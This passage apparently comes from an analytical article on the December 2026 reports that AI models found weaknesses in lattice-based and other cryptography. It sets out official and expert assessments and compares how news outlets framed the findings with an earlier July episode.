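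The papers are about lattices, which HAWK also used, but they concern problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST has already adopted. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about highly structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected.

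CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the fullest account of the algorithm's limits. The algorithm requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Even on such a machine, attacking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a scale CIRG calls "galactic". Trying every AES-128 key takes 2^128. The best earlier attacks on these standards are already far from practical, and the new one requires vastly more computation.

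The algorithm's improvement therefore appears only if designers scale the schemes up by enlarging each structured component of the lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the component size fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more components.

Anthropic also reported that it found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with an ordinary computer, or to attack unstructured lattice schemes with a quantum computer. Some of its other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. It said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, the company still considers both standards among the strongest public-key methods available.

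Cryptographers agreed that users were safe for now. Keegan Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography". The piece also includes a question on whether RSA, elliptic curves and AES are broken. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

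They differed more about the future. Aaronson wrote that some of the main post-quantum methods "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", and expects the field to fall back on less structured lattices, despite their larger keys. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the current standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also asks NIST to standardise more schemes with different designs. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards.

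Aaronson and CIRG disagree less than they seem to. Aaronson accepts that the attack is impractical, and CIRG expects it to improve in the near future. Neither can yet tell whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards themselves.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, issued a joint statement about discoveries affecting cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries to the government. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call the same day. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition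 to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also backed it.

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin noticed two signs that they did not: the NSA referred to companies in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. On 5 December, a joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

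The companies are withholding their methods, and CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* notes that the affected algorithms also remain undisclosed. Outsiders therefore have to take the findings on trust, which they never had to do with HAWK. They have some reason to, because British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Both companies also now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

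*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some early attempts to work out which methods are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". His advice covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda was more specific, concluding that common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might serve as a stopgap. He also thought the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned major progress in quantum hardware.

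Valsorda's reading fits the NSA's guidance. The agency tells operators to remove several widely used methods but suggests that 3,072-bit RSA may be enough for systems they can't yet upgrade. However, the NSA doesn't state that the listed methods have become weaker, and it had not approved any of them for those networks in the first place, so it could have written much the same list without a new discovery.

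If Valsorda is right, the people who feared for Bitcoin in November were closer to the truth than those who feared for RSA. Bitcoin signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not one that he names. Some owners may have moved their coins because of the warning. On 3 December, hours after it, four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes.

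### What reporters made of the warning

Several writers treated the NSA's warning as one about quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* correctly explains that the discoveries add to existing concerns about quantum computing, but its headline mentions only the quantum threat. CoinDesk connected the wallet movements to fears of quantum computing. Even *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, by the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), described the warning as high-profile attention to the need to prepare for quantum computers. This reading leaves out what was new, though the mistake is understandable because the remedy is called post-quantum cryptography.

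The official reassurance also became stronger in the press. The US agencies had ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which leaves room for an immediate threat to a few targets. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) shortened this to "no immediate threat" below its headline. The shorter version is probably accurate, since British officials used those words and the companies later wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but it goes further than the US agencies' statement.

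*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reversed the usual pattern of July. The headline is calm, and the line below it says there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. But the article opens by saying the government believes AI is getting closer to breaking the encryption that "all of modern life" depends on. That is much stronger than the agencies' remark about "some" cryptography.

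AFP's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (3 December 2026) carefully described the lattice papers as an advance on the mathematics behind "some next-generation cryptography", which added to fears that AI "could one day" break the codes people use. It also reported that the earlier rumours had focused on RSA. But like Anthropic's July post, it mentioned online banking within a few sentences of a result that doesn't affect online banking.

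### How the episode compared with July

| | July results | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the alarm began | After publication | Days or weeks before publication | Before the first official statement |
| What people feared for | AES, banks and blockchains | RSA, banks and Bitcoin | RSA, elliptic curves and Bitcoin |
| What the work concerned | Seven-round AES and HAWK | Problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography in use |
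| Where reports stated the limits | Usually just below the headline or in the first two paragraphs | Often in the headline | Usually near the top, in officials' words |
| What outsiders could check | Papers and code | Papers | Nothing |

The November rumours were harder to answer than the July alarm. In July, a worried reader could look up the disclaimers in Anthropic's post. On 29 November, a careful reporter could write only that no public evidence supported the rumours, as the Free Press Journal correctly did. But the companies were still holding back findings, so the lack of public evidence was a much weaker reason for calm than the disclaimers had been.

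Before 30 November, people also worried about the wrong systems, RSA and Bitcoin, which the lattice papers did not concern. The alarming reports in July had named the right algorithms, though they left out that the AES attack was on a version with fewer rounds, or that HAWK was still a candidate.

Once the papers were out, the headlines were better than in July. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* both included "theoretical", although "crack internet encryption" is still likely to worry people. In July, CyberScoop wrote in its headline that Anthropic had turned Mythos "loose on encryption algorithms". The headline of its editor's November report, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), continues "not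 a reason to worry".

The Next Web's coverage changed less. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, again leaves open whether anything in use is at risk. The answer, this time from Kalai, is again in the description for search engines. This comparison includes only a few outlets, but two of them covered both episodes.

Reporters may have done better this time because they had an independent assessment, from CIRG, on the day the papers came out. Some of CIRG's members had been reading drafts for two weeks. In July, Green published his assessment a day after the announcement, when many of the headlines were already online.

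The clearest reference back to July came from Coinbase. Otto reports that the exchange cited AI-assisted research that had found weaknesses in a proposed post-quantum signature design before it was deployed. The design is almost certainly HAWK, and the description is correct. To explain why people took Weis's link so seriously, the Free Press Journal mentioned his factoring of RSA-896 but not his paper on HAWK. The HAWK paper would have been the better reason, because that attack did contain new mathematics.
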